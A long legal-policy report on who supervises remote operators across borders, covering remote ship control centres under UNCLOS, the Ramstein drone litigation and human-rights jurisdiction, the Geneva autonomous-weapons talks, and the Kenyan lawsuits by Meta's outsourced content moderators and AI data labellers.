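Suppose SEA-KIT ran three large cargo ships from Essex under the flags of Panama, Liberia and Norway. Under the code, each country would certify the Essex centre for its own ship and decide how many staff the centre needed. All three would also have to approve a common plan for sharing the staff, which should stop the company from promising the same operator to three ships at once. Three foreign governments would therefore supervise a centre in Britain, but Britain would have no role under the code unless one of the ships flew its flag.

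Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, doubt that the law of the sea gives the flag state any authority over a remote operation centre on land. They point out that article 94 of UNCLOS, which most scholars assume covers these centres, belongs to the part on the high seas. Other provisions extend that part to some coastal waters but not to land. The article also refers to ships and their crews, which would not include an office in Essex.

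The ship and the centre might count as one unit, since the ship cannot operate safely without the centre. But UNCLOS treats ships as things that move, and in a dispute over Greenpeace's *Arctic Sunrise*, a tribunal found that a fixed Russian oil platform was not a ship. Treating an office building as one would therefore be hard to justify.

This objection is probably less serious than it sounds. Panama has undisputed authority over Panamanian ships, and it can make a ship's certificate conditional on how the company runs its centre. It could therefore require the Essex staff to hold certain qualifications without claiming that Essex was part of a ship. Halog and Margat's other objection is harder to answer, because if the centre refused to admit an inspector, Panama could withdraw the ship's certificate but could not force entry.

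Flag states often delegate routine inspections to classification societies, private organisations with offices around the world that check ships against technical standards. The code allows the same for remote centres. Panama could send a surveyor who already works in Britain, and the company would have good reason to cooperate because its ship could not operate from Essex without the certificate. Delegation is much less useful after an accident, when the company may have something to hide and a surveyor has no power to seize its records.

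Under the code, operators should keep logs for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. Pfeiler argues in EJIL: Talk! that a private contract with the company holding the data is not enough for the flag state to meet its duty under article 94, and wants agreements between governments that guarantee access. The argument is strongest if the host country blocks the data from leaving or the company stops cooperating. A company that kept logs for only the 30-day minimum might also delete them before the flag state could get them through a request for mutual legal assistance.

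But a flag state could also require the company to keep a second copy of the logs on a server in the flag state. Its courts could then order access without involving the host country. This would solve much of the problem Pfeiler describes without a new treaty, though it would not let anyone interview the staff or examine their workstations.

Suppose the master in Essex is Filipino and the Panamanian ship hits a fishing boat on the high seas. The UNCLOS rule that reversed the result in *Lotus* applies to the master and anyone else "in the service of the ship". If it covers a remote master, Panama (as the flag state) or the Philippines (as the master's own country) could prosecute but Britain could not, even though the suspect and the evidence were in Britain. The rule was written to protect sailors from arrest in foreign ports, without remote masters in mind.

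If the collision happened in another country's territorial sea, that country could prosecute under its own law in some circumstances. Its police might be able to board the ship, but they would not find the master aboard. The country could still detain the ship if it came into port, and the fishing boat's owner could ask a court to hold the ship until somebody provided security for the claim.

### What road traffic lacks

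Cars are also registered, but the country of registration is not expected to supervise whoever drives the car abroad. Road traffic therefore has no equivalent of the registry or flag state, and nothing like an international certificate for the control room. Creating these would probably require a treaty for road vehicles or a set of agreements between countries.

In aviation, the country where the aircraft will fly learns in advance where the pilot will be, and can refuse permission. This may be the simplest feature to copy and the most useful. A transport regulator could extend permit rules like California's to require the same of a taxi company, without waiting for other countries.

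Supervision by the registering country works well only if that country takes it seriously. Shipowners can choose their flag, and some choose one for its low costs or light regulation. Port inspections partly compensate for this, because even a badly supervised ship has to dock. An inspector in Rotterdam can find a cracked hull or a broken radar, but may see only a valid certificate when the problem is an exhausted operator in an office on another continent.

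Some flag states will also struggle to oversee autonomous ships. Governments told the IMO committee that many developing countries lack the necessary technical expertise and institutions, according to the IMO report. Delegating surveys to a classification society helps, but the flag state still needs someone who can judge the society's work.

The largest gap in both systems is that neither the Chicago Convention nor the ships code requires the host country to supervise the work done in the control centre. The host can enter the control room, question the staff and cut the power, but it may have little incentive to supervise if the aircraft and ships never come near its territory. An agreement could require the host to inspect the centre on behalf of the registry or flag state, because the host is the only country that can enter without another's permission.

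## What happens when an armed drone is controlled from another country?

In July 2025 Germany's highest court considered whether the constitution requires the government to act over the use of Ramstein, an American air base in Germany that relays signals to armed drones. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state, but had no such duty in this case.

Unlike the pedestrian in the taxi case, the Yemeni claimants were dealing with a single government that employed the crew, held the records and could have court-martialled anyone who broke its rules. Their problem was finding a court that would make that government answer to them.

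### From the crew to the target

A2 News' *Constitutional Court* describes a pilot in Florida whose commands travel by optical cable to the air base at Ramstein, because direct radio contact between the United States and Yemen is impossible. US forces built a satellite relay station at the base partly for this purpose, according to JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025). The station sends the commands on to the drone by satellite. Many American drone crews work in Nevada rather than Florida. A second crew near the drone's airfield usually handles take-off and landing, when the satellite delay would be most dangerous.

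The person who decides to fire may be in yet another place. A judgment of OVG NRW, the appeal court in Münster, describes a parallel German lawsuit over a strike in Somalia. The claimant in that lawsuit said that the US military's Africa headquarters and the air operations centre at Ramstein were both indispensable. If so, Germany was hosting some of the people who ran the operation as well as the equipment.

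A victim's family could try a court at each point in the chain.

| Place | What happens there | Whom the family could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The crew controls the drone | The US government | Judges leave decisions about strikes to the president and Congress |
| Germany | The base relays the signals | Germany, for allowing this use of the base | The family must show a serious risk of systematic violations |
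| Yemen | The missile hits | The US government | State immunity |

Relatives of the men killed in the Yemeni strike also sued in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case because it thought judges should not second-guess a decision to launch a strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate opinion calling congressional oversight "a joke".

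A Yemeni court would probably have to grant the United States immunity. In a 2012 dispute between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that a state keeps its immunity for what its armed forces do during an armed conflict, even when they kill people in the country where the court sits. The United States could raise the same defence in a German court, so the relatives sued Germany instead.

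### The lawsuit over the 2012 strike

In August 2012 an American drone killed a cleric and others in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. Relatives of the dead brought a case in Germany, which *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) traces through four courts. The US Air Force had told the German defence ministry about a relay station at Ramstein in April 2010 and again in November 2011, and said that it would also use the station to control armed drones abroad. Germany did not object to the building work.

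The relatives sued in Cologne in 2014. They asked the court to make Germany stop the United States from using Ramstein, and especially the relay station, for drone operations in Yemen. They did not ask for compensation. The court dismissed the claim in May 2015, concluding that the government had met its legal duties and could weigh them against "foreign and defense policy interests", as the Associated Press (2020) put it.

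The appeal court in Münster partly agreed with the relatives in March 2019. It ordered the German government to take suitable steps to satisfy itself that American drone operations in Yemen from Ramstein complied with international law, but did not order it to stop the flights. The judges had considerable doubts that the strikes were lawful and thought a general, non-binding assurance from Washington was completely inadequate.

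The government appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reversed the decision in November 2020. It held that data merely passing through Germany was too weak a connection to create a duty to protect. The court also found the government's diplomatic efforts sufficient, according to *Disappointing decision of the Federal Administrative Court Leipzig* (2020) by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). ECCHR is a Berlin organisation that supported the claimants.

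The relatives then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that Germany had failed to protect the right to life. The court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025, almost 13 years after the strike.

### The Constitutional Court's test

The Federal Constitutional Court had already extended constitutional rights beyond Germany's borders in a case about the country's foreign intelligence service. Its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) state that fundamental rights bind German authorities abroad, and that the protections against telecommunications surveillance also cover foreigners in other countries. But that case was about German officials' own actions, whereas in the Ramstein case another state had done the killing.

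The court began with a general mandate for Germany to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Individuals cannot sue on this mandate alone. It becomes a specific duty that they can enforce only if two conditions are met:

- There must be a sufficient connection to German state authority. The court looks at all the circumstances and requires a specific German contribution "of a certain weight".
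- There must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. Past violations can be evidence of this danger but do not prove it by themselves.

The people at risk need not be German or live in Germany. Claimants can use reports by human rights organisations and decisions of international courts as evidence. But judges must give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is defensible.

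Accounts of the court's ruling on the first condition differ. Frau and Brunner read the judgment as finding the connection sufficient, because the United States had built infrastructure in Germany for the signals, which did not pass through the country by chance. The osna.fm news report *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* says that the court left Germany's responsibility open. The claimants lost either way, because they failed on the second condition.

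The lawyers disagreed mainly about whom the United States may target in a conflict with an armed group, and how many civilian deaths the law permits in an attack on a lawful target. The court found the American interpretation defensible and American practice consistent with it. It therefore saw no serious danger of systematic violations, and Germany had no specific duty to act.

This test is hard for a bereaved family to meet. They could prove that one strike was unlawful and still lose, and the United States holds most of the evidence of a wider pattern. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for missing a chance to let judges properly review the government's view of international law. The criticism is persuasive, because a government has an obvious interest in finding its closest ally's conduct lawful. The court's reply is that the constitution gives foreign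 and security policy to the government and allows Germany to join military alliances. That is a good reason to be cautious about ordering a base to close, but a weaker reason to oppose the Münster order, which mainly required the government to check.

The case also shows that a host country cannot always send police into a control room on its own territory. Ramstein is German territory, but a police raid on an allied military base, unlike one on a taxi company's office, would have caused a diplomatic crisis and probably broken the agreements under which the troops are there. Germany's realistic options were to ask questions or to renegotiate what the Americans could do at the base.

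In February 2026, three of the court's judges relied heavily on the reasoning in the Ramstein judgment when they declined to hear a complaint about German permits for arms deliveries to Israel. Frau and Brunner were surprised that the judges mentioned Germany's reliability as an ally, since Israel is not in NATO and has no alliance treaty with Germany.

### When human rights treaties apply abroad

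The European Convention on Human Rights requires each member state to protect the rights of everyone "within their jurisdiction". Here, "jurisdiction" means the relationship a state must have with a person before it owes that person any rights under the treaty. This meaning is different from the three kinds of jurisdiction described at the start.

The European Court of Human Rights took a narrow view of jurisdiction in *Banković v Belgium* (2001). In April 1999 a NATO missile hit a television building in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead brought a case against the NATO countries that had joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that jurisdiction is mainly territorial and that these countries did not control Belgrade. It rejected the argument that a state has jurisdiction over anyone its actions harm, wherever they are.

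*Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011) reached the opposite result. The case concerned Iraqi civilians who died in Basra in 2003 during the British occupation, most of them in British security operations. The court held that Britain had authority over the people its soldiers killed because Britain had taken over tasks there that a government normally performs, including keeping order. It also accepted that a state acting abroad might have to protect only the rights relevant to the situation. This removed one of the reasons for the decision in *Banković*, where the court had refused to divide the convention's rights in this way.

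Neither case fits a drone strike in Yemen well. The United States had no troops running Khashamer, but an operator who follows one person on a screen is not in the same position as the pilots who bombed Belgrade either. Several other cases come closer:

- In *Pad v Turkey* (2007), Turkish helicopters had killed a group of Iranian men near the border. The court said it did not need to determine which side of the border they were on, because Turkey admitted that its helicopters had fired the shots. The complaint failed on another ground.
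- In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), the court held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over people caught up in five days of fighting in 2008, because neither army controlled the area amid the chaos.
- In *Carter v Russia* (2021), the court found that Russia was responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London. The poisoners had exercised physical power over his life at close range.
- In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*, decided six days before the Ramstein judgment, the court held that Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine brought the people they affected within its jurisdiction. It distinguished them from the chaotic fighting of 2008.

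A state can also owe relatives an investigation. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered a strike by American aircraft, which bombed two stolen fuel tankers and killed many civilians. In *Hanan v Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had to investigate the deaths properly, and that it had done so. The applicant and another relative of the dead also sued Germany for compensation. The Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear their complaint in 2020.

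None of these judgments binds the United States, which cannot join the European convention. The United States has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has long argued that the covenant applies only on American territory. The UN committee that monitors the covenant disagrees, and said in 2018 that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its military activities affect them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would plainly cover a drone strike, but individuals cannot complain to the committee about the United States, because it has not accepted the complaints procedure.

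### Is remote killing a form of control?

The European cases matter more for countries such as Britain, which is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and has flown armed drones from a base in Lincolnshire. In *Al-Saadoon*, an English case about shootings in Iraq, Mr Justice Leggatt reasoned in 2015 that killing someone is the ultimate form of physical control over them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016 and held that using lethal force is not enough by itself to establish jurisdiction.

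Leggatt's argument is stronger for drones than it was for a patrol in Basra. A drone crew may watch one person for hours, wait until the person is alone and call off the attack at the last moment. The crew has more time and information than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. If American agents had landed in Khashamer and arrested the cleric, human rights lawyers would mostly agree that he was under American control and so protected by human rights law. Rejecting Leggatt's argument would also have the odd result that he loses this protection if the Americans kill him from the air instead.

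The argument against jurisdiction is that a drone crew has less control over a person than soldiers who hold him prisoner. The soldiers can feed him, protect him from others and put him on trial, whereas the crew can only kill him or leave him alone. If the power to kill were enough, every bullet fired abroad would create jurisdiction, and the treaty's limit on jurisdiction would mean very little. Governments also say that humanitarian law already protects civilians and is better suited to armed conflict.

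*Al-Skeini* answers part of this. A crew that can only kill or refrain from killing could owe just one duty, to respect the right to life. The concern about limits is harder to answer, but a court could limit that duty to planned attacks on identified people. *Carter* supports that approach, although the poisoners were in the same city as their victim and the judges stressed this proximity. The Strasbourg court has not yet decided whether a pilot thousands of kilometres away can be close enough. The Ukraine judgment probably makes it harder for the court to hold that distance alone matters.

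### How military law reaches the crew

Even if no treaty protects the person the drone targets, American military law covers the drone's crew. The Uniform Code of Military Justice applies to serving members of the US armed forces anywhere in the world. A pilot in Nevada who deliberately ignores the rules for opening fire can be court-martialled there for disobeying orders, dereliction of duty or, in an extreme case, murder. Investigators do not need another country's permission to question the pilot or take the mission recordings.

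Unlike Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who work for contractors, a drone crew works directly for a state and cannot resign to avoid an inquiry. The crew usually operates from that state's own territory, so the foreign country involved is the one where the missile lands.

Military law can also hold people above the crew responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from many of those troops. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in 1946. The modern version of the doctrine in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established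 the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes.

That is a stricter standard than English courts applied to haulage bosses, who were not liable for carelessness alone. But it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is normally not a war crime. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and its military code has no separate offence of command responsibility, so prosecutors would have to charge a negligent American commander with something like dereliction of duty.

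A government with authority over a drone crew may still punish no one. On 29 August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a bomber. An Air Force investigation found serious errors but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon decided that December not to discipline anyone. The decision may have been legally correct, but the government was judging its own forces, and the victims' relatives could not appeal.

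If an intelligence agency carries out the strike, or a contractor's employees analyse the video, military law may not cover all the civilians involved. American criminal law still applies to them, and American police can arrest them if they work in the United States.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons do not cover a drone whose human pilot selects the target. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

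On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a draft from about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives the same outcome.

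Neither account mentions anything in the decision about where a responsible human must be. The expert group's earlier drafting gives a better idea of what a future instrument might require. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from that December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. It would limit where and for how long the weapon operates, but it sets no equivalent limits on the people in charge, so a commander on another continent could satisfy it.

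The draft would also require states to suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". The reference to persons would cover a crew's own government. The reference to territory might support an argument that a country like Germany must act when an attack depends on equipment on its soil, although its government could reply that the violation happened where the missile landed.

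Governments also disagree about how much supervision the wording on control requires. Before the September meeting ended, paragraph 36 of a draft recognised the need for human control and judgment, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph. During the meeting, the wording changed to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Turkey said that the words set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

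It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with it, while the September report covers components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase could include sensors and computers that only supply information for an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. On that reading, a relay station could be part of an autonomous weapon if the weapon used the station's signals to find or attack a target.

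But a weapon that chooses its own targets may not need a relay station during the attack. A country in Germany's position would then have less to inspect and less power to stop a strike. The state that launched the weapon could still identify the commander who approved its use, if it recorded who that was.

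## Who answers for offshore content moderators and data labellers?

Unlike the crew of an armed drone, who answer to one government, a content moderator in Nairobi may work for a contractor, apply an American company's rules and judge posts about a war in a third country. Former moderators in Kenya have been suing Meta, which owns Facebook, since May 2022. Kenyan judges have repeatedly refused to release Meta from the lawsuits, but they have not yet held a trial on whether it employed the moderators. European Union law requires large platforms to involve qualified staff in deciding users' complaints, but those staff can work anywhere.

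### What moderators and labellers do

On a large platform, software usually checks a post first. It estimates how likely the post is to break a rule, removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful cases to a queue, which can also include posts that users report. A moderator opens the next post in the queue and decides whether it stays up. Moderators therefore deal with harmless posts that the software flagged and harmful ones that it missed, and their decisions can become training examples for the next version of the software.

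Mahlet Yilma Lemma moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi from 2019. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an interim ruling in one of the lawsuits, includes her sworn account. She said she was told to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video and spend no more than about a minute on each ticket, and that she had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day. Her employer, the outsourcing company Sama, denied that moderators were under pressure to finish within a minute and said that 1,000 tickets at that pace would take about 16 hours. That objection is fair for the higher figure, but 500 tickets at a minute each would fill an ordinary shift.

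Labellers work at an earlier stage, for example by comparing two answers from a chatbot. The developer typically uses these comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answer labellers would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. A labeller's preferences can therefore affect millions of conversations that the labeller never sees.

### From Meta to a moderator in Nairobi

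Lemma was living in Ethiopia when she answered an advertisement for Amharic-speaking call-centre agents in Nairobi. Sama's offer letter gave the job title as content moderator, but she said she learned what the work involved only during training. Sama replied that it showed recruits samples of the material and let them withdraw.

At least two contracts separated the moderator from Meta, whose rules she applied. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama executive, told the court that Meta had outsourced its moderation to Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to a Kenyan subsidiary that employed the moderators. Alwala concluded that the subsidiary had no direct legal relationship with Meta. But according to the judge's summary, Alwala contradicted this in the same affidavit by saying that the subsidiary had signed two contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for labelling.

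The two sides agree about some parts of the arrangement and dispute others.

| Part of the job | Sama's account | The moderators' account |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for judging posts | Meta's policies | Meta's policies |
| Software | A system designed for moderating Meta's sites | The same system, which Meta used to control the work |
| Supervision | Sama's managers | Meta set the standards and targets |
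| Pay | Sama paid its own employees | Meta controlled how much they earned |
| Mental health support | Qualified counsellors and medical insurance from Sama | Unqualified counsellors, in a system that Meta controlled |
| Employment contract | With Sama's Kenyan company | Meta was an employer too |

Meta said it had no role in or influence over the redundancies that ended Lemma's job in 2023. But Alwala told the court that Sama had moved the last working day from 28 February to 31 March at Meta's request, because Meta's next contractor needed time to set up. A client that can delay dismissals by a month for its own convenience has some influence over them, though this does not make it the employer.

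### The lawsuits against Meta, Sama and Majorel

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, brought the first case in May 2022. He sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias's overview of the litigation, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

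Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama announced that it would make 260 moderators redundant. More than 130 others joined them. They alleged that the redundancies were a sham and retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel replied that it set its own recruitment criteria. Sama said it had chosen to leave moderation and concentrate on labelling data for AI.

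Meta's main defence was that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the later appeal judgment, records Meta's lawyer as saying that the two Meta companies, registered in Delaware and Dublin, had no "real or virtual presence" in Kenya. She also argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to foreign companies. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook earns money from millions of Kenyan users and that Meta pays Kenya's digital service tax.

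Meta's claim that it has no virtual presence in Kenya is hard to believe. But having millions of users does not make a company anyone's employer, so Mutemi's evidence about revenue answers only part of the objection. Her more relevant point was that the alleged mistreatment happened at a workplace in Nairobi, to people whom Sama had brought there to do Meta's work. Sama objected, even less convincingly, that Motaung could not sue because he was a foreigner who did not live in Kenya.

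The labour court made four main decisions in 2023:

- In February, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to dismiss Motaung's case against Meta. Motaung had not obtained permission to deliver the court papers abroad, and the judge gave him a chance to do so. He got the permission in January 2024.
- In April, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi rejected Meta's objections to the second case. He thought it did not matter whether the alleged violations happened in a physical or a virtual space within Kenya.
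- In June, Justice Byram Ongaya provisionally treated Meta as an employer of the moderators, either alone or jointly with its contractors.
- In December, Nderi refused to hold Meta in contempt for not paying the moderators' wages. He found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order to pay, according to TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

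Ongaya's June ruling went furthest, applying Kenya's workplace safety law to Meta. The law imposes duties on those who own or occupy a workplace as well as on employers, and Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned the moderators' digital workspace, its moderation software. This is an inventive reading of a 2007 act that was not written with such work in mind, and Ongaya accepted that the law might need improvement. He also found that moderation was inherently hazardous, which Sama had effectively conceded by offering counselling for a year after the redundancies.

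Ongaya's interim orders required Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mc Laughlin (2023), in *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*, notes that he also told government bodies to review the law on digital work, although none of them had appeared in court. In August 2023 Meta agreed to mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga. The mediation failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of using it to buy time.

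The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals against the February and April rulings on 20 September 2024. In practice, this means the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya, as ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported, but the judges did not settle Meta's objection to being sued there. They said the objection depended on disputed facts that only a trial could settle, such as whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators. Meta had also not supported its objection with sworn evidence. It can presumably make the same arguments again at trial.

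Nothias writes that the labour court held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer". After the appeal, this is best read as a provisional finding that a trial judge could reverse.

### The cases since 2024

Meta then asked the labour court to pause the second case while it tried to appeal to Kenya's Supreme Court. Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that Nderi refused. Further rulings were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without giving a new date. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) quotes Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, calling the delay "a profound failure" of the justice system.

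Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the two cases now run together, with 187 former moderators. In April, the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about her affidavit. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its system had no surveillance features. Her cross-examination could provide the best evidence yet about who controlled the work, but the court had not set a hearing date when it made the order.

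Other former workers have since brought claims. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a separate lawsuit against Meta and Sama. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

The amount at stake in the main case is unclear. ABC News reported $1.6 billion, but Nation.Africa reported 25.9 billion shillings, or roughly $200 million. The larger figure may come from a third Kenyan lawsuit, over hate speech in Ethiopia, in which the claimants want a $1.6 billion compensation fund.

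If the moderators win, they may still need courts in California or Ireland to enforce the judgment. Meta filed its evidence in 2023 "under protest" about the Kenyan court's authority, which might help it resist enforcement. The moderators' best source of payment within Kenya would probably be money that Kenyan advertisers owe Meta, if a court agreed that the money belonged to one of the companies the moderators had sued.

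### Kenya's attempt to protect foreign clients

The lawsuits threatened an industry that the Kenyan government wants to expand. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal problem to the president, William Ruto. In December 2024 Ruto told a public meeting that he had changed the law so that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again, but the bill was still before Parliament. It would have made outsourcing companies answerable for their workers' employment claims and protected their foreign clients.

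The case for the bill is that clients can easily go elsewhere. Moderation needs computers and people who speak the right languages, and several African countries can offer both. Kenya may lose the work if it is the only one where a client risks being treated as the employer. A clear rule would also spare both sides years of argument about who the employer is.

But the contractor may be unable to pay. Sama told the court in 2023 that keeping its moderators on would strain its finances and affect its other 3,000 staff, because Meta had been its only moderation client. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). If the law let workers sue only such a contractor, they would have little protection, and the client would have much less reason to check how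 the contractor treats them.

Kenyan courts have been more sympathetic to outsourced workers. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court in a different case held that these workers can join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Neither the ruling nor the bill would help a Kenyan moderator whose job had moved to another country.

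### Moderators in Ghana and Spain

Some of the work moved to Ghana. In April 2025 the *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 people were moderating Meta's content in Accra for Majorel, a company owned by the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Moderators there described depression, insomnia and drug abuse, and lawyers were preparing new claims. Teleperformance rejected the allegations and said it offered proper psychological support. If the Ghanaian cases go ahead, Meta could raise the same objections it raised in Kenya, and a Kenyan ruling would not bind the Ghanaian judges.

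A moderator in Spain had an easier way to get help. In January 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that his mental illness was a work accident. He had reviewed posts for Meta through a local subsidiary of Telus, a Canadian company. Spanish social security pays more when an illness results from work, and he did not have to prove that Meta employed him or take an American company to court.

The Spanish approach works because the country's insurance system pays workers no matter who employs them. It does not make Meta answer for the moderator's illness, and it did not protect the jobs. In 2025, Telus announced more than 2,000 redundancies in Barcelona after Meta ended the contract.

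### Labelling for OpenAI and Scale AI

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its workers read and classified examples of violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter to recognise it. *TIME* magazine published documents and interviews about this work in January 2023. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that. Sama said the difference covered costs such as infrastructure, benefits and quality checks.

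OpenAI told *TIME* that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. The labellers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Like Meta, OpenAI could say that another company managed the workers whose judgments it needed.

In February 2022 Sama also collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI, which workers in Nairobi had to look at. Sama classified some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. This is probably the clearest known example of an instruction going wrong between a developer and its contractor.

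Sama's labellers at least had an employer. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes people who had worked on TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT content organising together in Kenya. Labellers on Remotasks, an online platform that belonged to the American company Scale AI, were freelancers who logged in from home, took whatever tasks were available and were paid for each one.

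The *Washington Post* estimated in August 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines did such tasks. It interviewed 36 current and former freelancers, and all but two said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Reporters did not choose the 36 at random, so the proportion may be lower among all freelancers. A freelancer in Mindanao with an unpaid task worth a few dollars has no realistic way to sue a company in San Francisco. In March 2024 Remotasks closed its service in Kenya at short notice, and its freelancers there had no right to redundancy pay.

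Low pay also affects data workers in the United States. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 people there who do data work for AI. Their median pay was $15 an hour, a quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about paying their bills. The sample was small, and it may well over-represent unhappy workers because the union recruited through its own networks. Still, most of these workers were struggling even though they lived under the same law as the developers.

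### Does the Platform Work Directive cover labellers outside the EU?

The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant for people in the position of Remotasks freelancers, but it does not cover those in the Philippines. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to platforms that organise work performed in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters, so it covers a labeller in Madrid who works for an American platform but not one in Manila who works for a platform in Berlin.

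The directive makes it easier for the workers it covers to prove employment. If the facts point to the platform directing and controlling the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. In the Kenyan litigation, a similar presumption might have saved years of argument about Meta's role, although the directive was not written for a chain like Sama's, in which each moderator already has an employer. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

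The territorial limit is understandable, since European labour inspectors have no power to visit a flat in Mindanao. But it could give platforms a reason to send tasks abroad, where the same work would carry fewer obligations. Another EU directive, on corporate due diligence, will require very large companies to look into abuses at their suppliers, including foreign ones. Lawmakers have narrowed this directive and delayed it until 2029.

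### Do labellers' backgrounds and conditions affect the model?

There is good evidence that people in different countries label the same material differently. Nayeon Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether 1,580 English posts were hate speech. The five groups gave the same answer for only 56% of the posts, and the two groups that differed most disagreed on 26%. Some of this disagreement would appear even between two groups from the same country.

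In a larger study by Aida Davani and colleagues, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated how offensive 4,500 sentences were. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and these differences were related to the raters' moral values. A developer that moves a labelling contract from Nairobi to Manila may therefore get different labels even if both teams are equally careful.

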